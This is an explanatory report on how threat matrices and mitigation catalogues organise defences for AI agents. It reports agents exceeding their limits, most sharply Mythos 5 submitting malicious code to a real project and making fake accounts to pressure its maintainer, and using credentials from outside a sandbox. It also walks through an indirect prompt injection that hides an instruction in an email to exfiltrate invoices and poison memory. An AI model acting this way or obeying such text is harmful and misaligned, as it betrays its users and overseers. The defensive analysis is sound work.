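# How catalogues of defences against AI threats are organised by layer, and what each layer can stop

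## What a threat matrix and a mitigation catalogue are

A threat matrix is a table of known attacks on a class of computer systems. Its columns are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack, such as getting in or stealing data, and the entries in each column are methods for reaching that goal. A mitigation catalogue is a maintained list of measures that make those methods less likely to work or limit the damage, with each measure linked to the attacks it addresses. Security teams plan tests from the matrix, compare their defences with the catalogue, and look for attacks that nothing they have installed would stop. The best-known example is ATT&CK, which covers corporate networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, also maintains ATLAS, a counterpart for systems that contain AI. Much of what MITRE has added to ATLAS since 2025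 concerns AI agents.

### How an agent works, and how an attacker steers it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. For example, an office assistant might read its user's email, search the company's files and send messages. A user might ask it to find the renewal date in the supplier contract and send it to Mike. The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and anything the assistant has kept in memory from earlier sessions into a single prompt. The model responds with a tool call, here a file search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model uses the longer prompt to produce the next step, first opening the contract, then looking up Mike's address and finally sending the message. The loop ends when the model writes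 a final reply instead of a tool call.

In conventional software, a programmer normally fixes the order of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on its inputs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, identifies this as one of the main differences from traditional systems. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI risks, explains that instructions, the request and background data are merged into one prompt, and calls separating trusted commands from untrusted information a primary security challenge. Developers mark the boundaries with special control tokens, which the model is trained to respect but can ignore.

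Prompt injection exploits that weakness. It is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction, though the term also covers hostile instructions that someone types straight into the chat. For example, an employee might tell the office assistant to disregard its rules and fetch the payroll file. If the assistant's account can open payroll and the employee's cannot, the employee has gained access through the assistant. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community that publishes advice on software security, calls this the "confused deputy" problem, an established term for cases where a program has more privileges than the person giving it orders.

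An attacker needs no access to the assistant to carry out an indirect prompt injection. Suppose a stranger sends the user an email that contains an ordinary greeting and, below it in white text on a white background, an instruction to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address. The user sees only the greeting. When the user later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant loads the whole message, so the stranger's instruction enters the same prompt as the user's request. If the model follows it, the assistant uses access that the user gave it for honest purposes to search the files and send the invoices out. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists white-on-white text as one of several hiding places, along with image pixels and file metadata. It has a separate entry for injections that lie dormant until some event triggers them. Google's example of a delayed attack is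 a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word.

### Tactics, techniques and mitigations

The vocabulary for describing such attacks is older than language models. In 2010 MITRE set up FMX, a heavily monitored part of its own working network where researchers tested ways to detect attackers assumed to be already inside. One team imitated known hacking groups while a second tried to detect the first, and both needed a shared list of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version of that list to September 2013 and its public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part of the list that covers corporate networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

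A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In the tactic called Credential Access, for example, the attacker wants account names and passwords. Dumping stored credentials from an operating system is one technique for getting them, and reading them from the memory of a particular Windows process is a sub-technique. A procedure is the exact way a particular group did this in a real intrusion. A technique can serve several tactics. Tactics stay fairly stable because attackers' goals do.

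Strom and colleagues defend this middle level of detail because broad models of an attack's phases omit the individual actions a defender could block, while databases of particular software flaws omit the circumstances in which an attacker would use them. A technique is specific enough for a defender to match it with a countermeasure, and general enough to remain useful when the malware changes.

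The countermeasures, called mitigations, are security concepts and classes of technology, such as network segmentation, that can prevent a technique from succeeding. They are never named products. In practice, the term also covers measures that only limit the harm, such as data backup. Some techniques have no mitigation, so the mitigation link in their entries is empty.

Strom and colleagues warn against working through the matrix as a checklist, which a full set of links can tempt an organisation to do. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. It falls under a listed technique because intruders run it to learn about the system they have entered. Technicians also use it to fix faulty connections, so an alert on every use would be excessive. Watching for ipconfig doesn't fully cover the technique either, because other commands return the same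 information. The matrix also relies on public reports, and most organisations never publish their incidents.

### The same format for AI

In October 2020, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, released with MITRE and with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. At the time, the field was worried about poisoned training data, stolen models, and inputs altered to make a model misread them. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that most practitioners had not yet reckoned with such attacks. More organisations joined for a second version in spring 2021, and MITRE reports that the group renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

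MITRE (2023) modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK and intends the two as complements. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in ATLAS refer to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers any way of reaching a model to study it or feed it input, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS in October 2023. One of the incidents from that year that led to the expansion to generative AI resembles the office assistant's case. MITRE describes how a malicious website, read through a ChatGPT plugin, could take over a chat session and extract the conversation history.

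The email attack on the office assistant has the following steps in ATLAS's terms, including an additional one in which the stranger gains lasting access.

| Attacker's goal (tactic) | What happens | Technique in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The stranger's email reaches the inbox, and the assistant loads the hidden instruction | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) |
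| Persistence | The instruction makes the assistant save a false "preference" to its memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Collection | The assistant searches the company's files for invoices | Data from AI Services |
| Exfiltration | The assistant emails the invoices to the stranger | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The breakdown is useful because a defender who cannot prevent the injection may still be able to prevent the theft. If the assistant tries to follow the hidden instruction but cannot write to outside addresses, it cannot send the invoices out of the company by that route.

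### What agents added

Most of that table would not apply to a chatbot that only writes text. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute the recent growth of ATLAS partly to agents making decisions and acting across different systems with less human oversight. Because agents have tools, an attacker who steers the model can use whatever the model can use. OWASP adds that an agent can combine tools in ways nobody planned for, even when each tool enforces its own restrictions.

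An agent needs credentials to use tools. It typically signs in to other services with its own machine accounts and keys, which may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session. MITRE notes that developers often leave these keys in plain configuration files for convenience, so an intruder who reads the file gets direct access to the systems behind the agent. If the agent has memory, an injection can persist after the conversation in which it arrived. Because an agent often works outside any session with its user, a long run can go wrong while nobody is watching.

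Kim and colleagues present this as trading security for flexibility, and rate agents on seven dimensions, from how far the agent can trust its inputs to how much it remembers. The office assistant would rate near the risky end of most of them. Anyone can send it email, and it can open sensitive files, take actions as well as look things up, and keep memories between sessions. It is safer on tools because its developer chose all of them. An agent that can add tools from third parties gives attackers another way in.

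### Three sources of harm

So far the harm has come from an outside attacker who works through the agent's inputs, such as an email, a shared document or the chat box.

Harm can also come from a compromised component, a part the agent relies on that someone has tampered with. The model may have a backdoor from its training that a particular input activates, or someone may have written false entries into the memory store. Kim and colleagues regard attacks that need this inside access as the most severe and the least practical to carry out. They class poisoned tools as outside attacks, because an attacker can plant instructions in a third-party tool's description without touching the agent. For whoever defends the office assistant, though, a poisoned tool still behaves like a compromised component. A filter on incoming mail won't stop hostile instructions in a calendar tool's description.

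The remaining source is an agent that oversteps its task with no attacker involved. Google calls such actions accidental "rogue actions" and attributes them to mistakes in planning, reasoning or interpreting the situation. Ambiguity can be enough to cause one. For example, if a user has two contacts named Mike, the assistant might send contract details to the wrong one.

The format inherited from ATT&CK fits this last case badly. MITRE defines every tactic in ATLAS as something an adversary does, so the matrix has no column for the message to the wrong Mike. The mitigations are not limited to adversaries in this way. Under the ATLAS entry on training models to behave well, actions should "remain in scope of the designated task", regardless of who or what might cause them to stray. Google links user approval and limited permissions to both accidental and malicious rogue actions. This is sensible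 because a limit on what the assistant can send works the same way whether a stranger or a misunderstanding prompted the message.

### Four layers

Where a measure acts in the system largely decides what it can stop. Sorted by that criterion, the measures fall into four layers.

The **model and prompt layer** contains the training, instructions, and filters that shape or screen the text going into and out of the model. For the office assistant, one example is a system prompt instruction to treat the contents of emails as untrusted data and never as orders. MITRE recommends such instructions.

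The **permission layer** governs which accounts, data and actions the agent may use, and which of them need a person's approval. Its central idea is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. While the office assistant summarises the inbox, for example, it may read mail but not send it. Google treats least privilege as an upper bound and wants permissions to adapt to each request. MITRE adds that an agent acting for a user should hold no permission the user lacks. That rule would have blocked access to the payroll file.

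The **environment layer** is where the agent runs, including its machine, network connections and stored memory. The typical measure is a sandbox, an isolated place to run code with limited access to files, the network and other systems. Suppose the office assistant writes a program to add up the figures in an attached spreadsheet. The system runs the program in a container that has no network connection, and rebuilds the container from a clean copy before each run. Hostile code in the attachment could then read only that spreadsheet and could not send it anywhere.

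The **monitoring layer** consists of records of what the agent did and the people and programs that examine those records. The company logs each of the assistant's tool calls and the identity it acted under, and an alarm goes off when the assistant reads a message from a stranger and then sends files to an address it has never used before.

The line in the system prompt and the missing right to send mail are different kinds of defence. An instruction makes good behaviour more likely, but the injected text in the email is also an instruction, and the model has to resolve the conflict each time. A mail server that doesn't allow this account to send blocks the message whatever the model writes, because the check runs in ordinary code outside the model.

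Some measures fall between these. A filter runs outside the model, so the model cannot override it, but the filter is often a trained classifier that makes errors, and MITRE notes that encoding hostile text in another format may get it past the filter. Logging works whatever the model does, but it does not prevent an attack on its own.

A measure that holds regardless still stops only what it checks for. If the office assistant is allowed to write to everyone in the address book, no permission rule will catch a message to the wrong Mike, though a user who reads the message before approving it might. The file that sets the assistant's permissions must also be stored where the assistant cannot change it. MITRE lists tampering with an agent's configuration files as a separate technique, which includes an attacker switching off the setting that requires human approval.

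## How the main catalogues sort their mitigations

MITRE labels each mitigation in ATLAS by the kind of work it requires and the stage of a system's life when a team should do that work, rather than by layer. Other catalogues sort by the part of the system a measure protects, by when in an attack it takes effect, or by what the agent can do. People use catalogues to look for gaps, but a scheme reveals gaps only in the property it sorts by. For example, a company could have a mitigation for every stage of development and still have nothing to stop the office assistant from mailing out an invoice.

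### One ATLAS entry, field by field

ATLAS is a structured text file that both people and software can read. The July 2026 file contains 37 mitigations, numbered AML.M0000 to AML.M0036. AML.M0030 addresses the office assistant's problem with the stranger's email.

| Field | Content for AML.M0030 |
|---|---|
| Name | Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data |
| Description | Limit the use of tools once untrusted data enters the prompt, for example by blocking automatic tool calls or asking the user to confirm them |
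| Lifecycle phases | Deployment |
| Category | Technical - AI |
| Dates | Created 29 October 2025, modified 23 December 2025 |
| Techniques it mitigates | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The description is advice and leaves the settings to the reader. The office assistant, for example, might call its tools freely as long as the prompt contains only the user's request and the company's own files. Once it loads a message from a stranger, the program around the model might refuse further tool calls or show each one to the user first. MITRE suggests a stricter limit where the consequences could be worse, so the company might still let the assistant look up a calendar entry after loading such a message, but require the user's approval before it sends mail.

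Other documents and tools refer to an entry by its identifier, so one wrong digit sends the reader to the wrong place. For example, the July entry on guardrails (filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model) in ATLAS itself recommends AI Telemetry Logging, which is AML.M0024, but links to AML.M0021, the entry on prompt instructions.

MITRE sorts its mitigations into six lifecycle phases: Business and Data Understanding, data preparation, model building, model evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. AML.M0030 belongs to Deployment alone, so a company can adopt it with a model it bought from someone else. Predictive AI Model Hardening, which can include training a model on deliberately altered inputs, belongs to the data and model-building phases, and only whoever builds the model can apply it. At least 13 entries are labelled Monitoring and Maintenance, but most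 have little to do with watching an agent. They carry the label because teams should keep doing that work after launch, as with User Training and Sanitize Training Data.

Each link in the file connects one mitigation to one technique and includes a sentence on how the measure hinders the attack. AML.M0030 has three links, all with the same explanation, that the measure can stop adversaries from calling tools through prompt injection. A defender can also start from an attack and use the links to find mitigations for it. For example, at least 12 mitigations link to AI Agent Tool Invocation, the technique of getting an agent to use its tools for the attacker. They range from a line in the system prompt to a sandbox.

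That list is not ranked. Every link has the same type, "mitigates", whether the measure blocks the technique or only helps someone notice it. Logging is listed as mitigating prompt injection, for example, though MITRE says only that it can help identify unsafe prompts. The number of links doesn't indicate strength either. Guardrails have 23 and human approval has 3, mostly because so many attacks on language models pass through text that a filter could inspect. MITRE grades the techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, according to how far anyone has taken the attack in practice, but it doesn't grade the mitigations. ATLAS therefore shows whether attackers have used a technique in a real incident, but not whether anyone has tested the countermeasure against a determined attacker.

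### What the categories separate

Of the 37 mitigations, 17 are categorised as Technical - AI, 12 as Technical - Cyber and 7 as Policy. The remaining one, AI Red Team, is in all three categories. The categories roughly match who in a company would do the work, which makes them a sensible way to assign tasks. Machine-learning engineers clean training data and adjust models, the security department configures accounts and scans for vulnerabilities, and managers decide how much the company publishes about its systems.

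Borderline entries are sorted less consistently. The three entries on an agent's permissions are classed as Technical - Cyber, but the entry that requires a person to approve the agent's actions is Technical - AI. Requiring users to log in before they reach a production model is classed as Policy, although a login check is a technical control. A limit on how many requests a user may send is Technical - Cyber, while a limit on how much computing each request may use is Technical - AI.

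These categories don't show which measures will hold when the model misbehaves, though that would matter little to a project manager. Generative AI Guidelines, the entry on prompt instructions, has the same category as AML.M0030, although a company can enforce only AML.M0030 from outside the model. An organisation could adopt a dozen measures marked Technical - AI and be unable to tell from the label how many depend on the model's cooperation.

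### How other schemes divide the field

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) sorts by architecture, meaning the parts an agent system is built from. It is a method of threat modelling, or working out in advance what could go wrong with a system. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, and wrote it for security engineers, AI researchers and developers.

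Huang argues for a new method, MAESTRO, by comparing it with six older ones. One of these is STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it does not cover poisoned training data, the unpredictable choices of an autonomous agent, or agents that affect one another, such as trading agents that secretly coordinate to manipulate prices. The older methods would still catch many of the problems with the office assistant, since a forged sender address is spoofing whether or not a language model is involved. Huang accepts this and builds MAESTRO as an extension of the older categories.

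The method divides an agent system into seven layers, which are narrower than the four layers introduced earlier and follow a different principle:

1. Foundation Models: the language model itself.
2. Data Operations: the databases and document stores from which the agent retrieves information.
3. Agent Frameworks: the software with which developers build the agent.
4. Deployment and Infrastructure: the servers and containers.
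5. Evaluation and Observability: the tests, logs and monitoring tools.
6. Security and Compliance: the controls that run through all the other layers.
7. Agent Ecosystem: the market of applications, users and other agents.

Huang calls the sixth layer vertical because it cuts across the rest. Security controls belong to more than one part of a system, so a scheme that sorts by part needs a separate category for them. The layer also covers attacks on the AI agents a company uses for its own defence, such as poisoning a security agent so that it no longer recognises a threat.

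The *Mitigation Catalog*, a public list for use with MAESTRO, sorts its controls into four types as well as by the seven layers. Preventive controls stop a threat from occurring, detective controls identify it during or after the attack, corrective controls help the organisation recover, and deterrent controls discourage people from trying. Each control's identifier gives its layer and type. L3-P1, for example, is the first preventive control in the third layer, a list of the tools each agent may call. L3-C3 is a corrective control in the same layer, which isolates an agent suspected of being compromised. Deterrent controls have the letter R, for "Retardant/Restraint", presumably because detective controls already use D. Each entry ends with the numbers of the threats the control addresses. The first six layers contain 90 controls.

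Gaps are easier to see on the grid than in ATLAS. If the developer of the office assistant has installed an input filter, restricted the assistant's accounts and switched on logging, the corrective column is still blank. Nobody has planned how to restore the assistant's memory after a stranger plants a false "preference" in it, or which of its past actions to check. ATLAS also has advice on restoring memory, but it is inside the description of Memory Hardening.

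The makers of a grid are also tempted to fill every cell, and some entries in the deterrent column fit poorly. One is a notice in the user interface that the company logs and monitors all inputs. This might deter the employee who wants to reach the payroll file through the assistant, but the stranger who sends the email with white text never sees it. Another entry, on making stakeholders aware of fines and legal action, lists misaligned and deceptive behaviour by the agent among the threats it addresses. That awareness could make managers more careful, but it is hard to see how it would deter the model.

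The same measure can fall under different types, just as it can fall under different MITRE categories. The *Mitigation Catalog* classes logging a model's inputs as detective, an audit trail of tool calls as deterrent, and an audit log that nobody can alter as preventive, because it prevents people from denying or erasing what they did. All three classifications are defensible, since a control's type, and so its place in the grid, depends on which threat the reader has in mind.

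Some official guidance sorts practices only by when they are carried out. In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) describes ten voluntary practices that run from preparing for an incident to reporting it.

OWASP's guide to agentic threats starts with six questions about the agent's features, such as whether it plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools or works with other agents. Each yes leads the reader to a group of numbered threats. The first edition, from February 2025, lists fifteen threats, and the *Mitigation Catalog* uses the same numbers. The office assistant keeps memories and calls tools, so its developer would look at memory poisoning, tool misuse and several other threats, but could skip those that arise only between agents.

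OWASP sorts the measures in its guide into six playbooks that follow the same groups. One covers memory, another covers tools, and a third covers the people who review an agent's decisions and may tire of doing so. Each playbook divides its steps into proactive, reactive and detective ones. The arrangement by playbook suits a developer who is still designing an agent, because it shows what security work a feature will need before anyone has built it. A developer who gives the office assistant a memory, for example, also needs to follow the memory playbook. The drawback is that general measures such as logging appear in more than one playbook.

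Google's map of AI risks, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), separates the controls that fall to the company that creates a model from those that fall to the company that builds a product with it. The map shows an AI system as connected components and marks where each risk enters, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. The extension for agents adds components such as the reasoning core, memory and tools. Its controls for agents are few and broad: user approval, limited permissions, and records of what the agent did. The map is perhaps the most practical of these schemes for a company that buys its model. The office assistant's developer, for example, cannot retrain another firm's model but can block the assistant from sending mail.

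The newest scheme, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it describes mitigations for the attacks' consequences. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems and indexes attacks on them separately, and the public can comment until 18 December 2026. NIST intends the draft to serve people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern such systems, and to provide a common vocabulary for later standards.

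Sorting by the attacker's knowledge is useful for deciding which attacks to worry about, because a stranger who can only send email to the office assistant has far fewer options than someone who can read its system prompt. Sorting this way is less useful for choosing a defence, because the same limit on outgoing mail would stop both.

Some practitioner matrices treat the agent itself as the adversary and list the same kinds of measures against it. The *Mitigation Catalog* similarly lists output validation and access revocation as defences against misaligned or rogue agents.

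### The ATLAS mitigations in four layers

The sorting in the following table is this report's own, because MITRE does not assign its mitigations to the four layers used here. The table lists each mitigation under the layer where it has its main effect.

| Layer | ATLAS mitigations | MITRE's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Generative AI Guardrails (M0020); Generative AI Guidelines (M0021); Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022); Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (M0033) | Technical - AI |
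| Permission | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (M0019); Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0026); Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (M0027); AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (M0028); Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029); Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (M0030) | All three |
| Environment | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (M0004); Restrict Library Loading (M0011); Code Signing (M0013); Verify AI Artifacts (M0014); Vulnerability Scanning (M0016); AI Bill of Materials (M0023); Memory Hardening (M0031); Segmentation of AI Agent Components (M0032); Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (M0036) | All three |
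| Monitoring | AI Telemetry Logging (M0024) | Technical - Cyber |
| None | User Training (M0018); AI Red Team (M0035) | Policy for the first, all three for the second |

The table lists 22 of the 37 entries. Six of the others apply to predictive models, such as face recognition systems, and have "predictive" in their names. Five keep models and technical information from attackers, three concern training data and the validation of models, and one detects deepfakes. Several of these matter to whoever builds the model inside an agent, but they offer little to a company that wants to control what the finished agent does.

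The environment row is the most mixed. Segmentation isolates a running agent, while code signing and the AI Bill of Materials, a list of everything that went into a system, deal with the components the agent was built from. They share a row because they all concern the surroundings the agent depends on. Both kinds of measure are relevant to a poisoned software package inside a sandbox.

### Entries that fit several layers or none

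Guardrails are the hardest entry to place because MITRE lists eight kinds, and they don't all belong to the same layer. Some screen the user's messages or the model's replies for hostile instructions and private data, and these clearly belong to the model and prompt layer. Another kind controls permissions. It checks an agent's tool calls before they run, including whether the agent is allowed to make them, and requires a person's approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. MITRE also wants guardrail decisions logged, and includes monitoring after deployment among the places to use guardrails. A vendor could therefore sell a text classifier, a permission check or an alarm under the same ATLAS identifier.

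The techniques behind guardrails differ just as much. A rule that allows mail only to listed addresses gives the same answer for a given address every time, no matter what an attacker writes. A second language model that checks for suspicious messages can catch attacks nobody wrote a rule for, but the hostile text it reads might manipulate it too. The table puts guardrails in the model and prompt layer because most of the eight kinds inspect text. Anyone comparing two products should first find out which kind each one is.

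MITRE's entry on memory separates guardrails from memory hardening more clearly. Guardrails evaluate content during an interaction, while memory hardening controls who may write to the agent's stored memory, records where each item came from and allows a return to an earlier version. A filter may still check what goes into memory, but MITRE states that filtering does not replace those controls. Memory hardening is therefore in the environment row, even though its category is Technical - AI and the poisoned memories eventually reach the model as text.

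Human approval is a permission because it comes before the action. The office assistant prepares a message to an outside address, and the mail goes out only if the user agrees. Approval is also a form of oversight, because it depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Removing the assistant's right to send mail works regardless of the hour or the number of requests, but a tired reviewer may miss a problem. The *Mitigation Catalog* separates the two roles. Confirmation of sensitive actions is a preventive control in the ecosystem layer, while checks for reviewers who approve everything without looking are detective controls under Evaluation and Observability.

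A human approval step is weaker when it exists only as a prompt instruction than when the surrounding program enforces it. One of the prompt instructions that MITRE recommends tells the model to request approval before it takes risky actions with untrusted content in the prompt. If the office assistant has only this instruction, a hidden line in an email may persuade the model that the user has already agreed. If the surrounding program holds every outgoing message until the user clicks a button, persuading the model is not enough to get a message sent. When the model follows the instruction, both arrangements show the user the same dialogue box, and a compliance form that asks whether a human approves the agent's actions would get a yes for either.

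User training and red teaming act on people and organisations. MITRE's training entry covers teaching developers about malicious AI components and teaching users to recognise deepfakes and phishing. A trained employee may report a strange email before the assistant summarises it, but the training does not change the assistant. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses first. MITRE's red teaming entry has 33 links to techniques, ten more than the guardrails entry. The accompanying text mostly consists of instructions to attempt an attack and then fix whatever let it through, such as a missing permission, a poor filter or an absent alarm. Red teaming helps only if someone acts on its findings, and the resulting repairs belong to the other layers, so counting it as a fifth layer of defence would count those repairs twice.

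Only one MITRE entry, AI Telemetry Logging, is plainly about monitoring, while the *Mitigation Catalog* has 28 detective controls, four in each of its seven layers. Part of the difference comes from how finely each catalogue divides its measures. MITRE's entry covers the model's inputs and outputs, the agent's intermediate steps, its access to data, its tool calls, any installation commands and the identity under which it acted. A more detailed list would split these into half a dozen controls. Other MITRE entries also include some monitoring. The one on query limits recommends watching for attackers who spread their requests over several accounts, and the one on memory recommends auditing reads and writes.

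Much of the remaining imbalance probably comes from modelling ATLAS on ATT&CK, whose mitigations are preventive by definition and whose advice on detection is in separate entries. The single row for monitoring in the table therefore does not mean that monitoring matters less than the nine entries on the environment. But a company working from the ATLAS mitigations alone will find much more advice on what to record than on who should read the records, or what they should do when the office assistant sends an invoice to an address it has never used.

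## Model and prompt measures: training, instructions and filters

The office assistant's developer rents its model from another company, so within the model and prompt layer it controls only the system prompt and the filters. It cannot change the training data or most of the alignment training. Measures in this layer make bad behaviour less likely but do not rule it out, so most of the evidence for them is failure rates in tests.

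### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can find and delete training data about breaking into computers, which should make the model worse at helping someone do it. MITRE has an ATLAS entry on cleaning training data, but it mainly covers poisoned examples that an attacker has slipped in. MITRE recommends finding and removing these before training, and repeating the search if the model keeps learning from new data. It also recommends a content policy to keep out unwanted material, such as explicit or offensive language. That policy could also cover dangerous technical knowledge, though the entry doesn't mention it.

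A rare measurement of how much this helps comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run them, so training data matters more for it than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. People who download the weights can run the model without any filter, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after its release. Alignment training still affects a downloaded model, but MITRE warns that further fine-tuning can remove its effects.

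While Moonshot was training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed this to security material in the general data for an intermediate training stage and in the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. For the October 2026 release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

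The company then tested versions trained with and without that data. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code the agent chose. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without the data, solved 81%. Constantin gives 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3. Removing the data therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the rest probably came from general programming skill, since reading unfamiliar source code and tracing a crash help with both attacking and repairing software.

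According to Maier, Moonshot does not want open weights to extend what attackers can do with AI, and justifies the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also says open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. K3.1 Pro still solves four in five exploit tasks, so it has not lost the capability, though helping defenders may be a good reason to publish it. It is also a further-trained version of K3, so the removal presumably left in place much of what K3 had learned.

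Removing training data does almost nothing for the office assistant. Searching a mailbox for invoices and forwarding them requires no knowledge of hacking, and a model without those skills would be useless to the company. Removing data works best against users who want dangerous help and agents that might break into other systems, and only for skills that honest users don't need.

### Training a model to stay on task

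ATLAS describes alignment as training a model towards human values, goals or principles. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses and adjusts the model so that similar responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. For agents, MITRE recommends also training on examples of correct tool calls and having the agent practise in a realistic environment, where the reward can depend on what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

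Developers use similar methods to train resistance to prompt injection. They build practice tasks in which an email, web page or tool result contains a hostile instruction, and reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying it. One version teaches the model to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI placed the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text returned by tools. They trained GPT-3.5 to reject lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones, which made it more resistant even to kinds of attack absent from the training.

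Under this ranking, the office assistant should write its summary in French if the user asks, because the developer's instructions allow it. It should not obey an email that tells it to forward the invoices, because neither the developer nor the user wanted that. But the model has to recognise where each piece of text came from and whether two instructions conflict. It learned to do both from examples, and may fail in situations unlike those examples.

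An accident in July 2026 showed in unusual detail how far training keeps a model within its task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, 10 of which involved unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The agents had internet access and UK AISI had switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so training was nearly the only defence left.

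*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
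| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low rate can have causes other than good alignment. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a network it thought was real.

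The newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. They also recognised that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because part of it may come from the later models being better at spotting the test.

Another set of tests had similar results and has the same weakness. Anthropic places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records whether they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that they did so in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2, a large drop within a few months. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than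 other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In separate audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. It concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about the size or even the direction of the effect. Without such an estimate, a company should be cautious about expecting its own agent to match the 3.1% rate measured in the test.

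### Instructions in the system prompt

Instructions are the cheapest measure in this layer and the quickest to change. ATLAS calls them guidelines, and they can go in the system prompt, in a template, or in policy text that the program appends to each request. MITRE suggests telling the model to stay on the application's subject, to cite sources or say when it has none, and not to reveal credentials or private data. Developers should test the instructions with attacks and revise them when they fail.

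Good instructions also prevent some accidents. If the system prompt tells the office assistant to ask whenever a name matches more than one contact, the contract details are less likely to reach the wrong Mike. The instruction only has to serve as a reminder, because no hostile text is competing with it.

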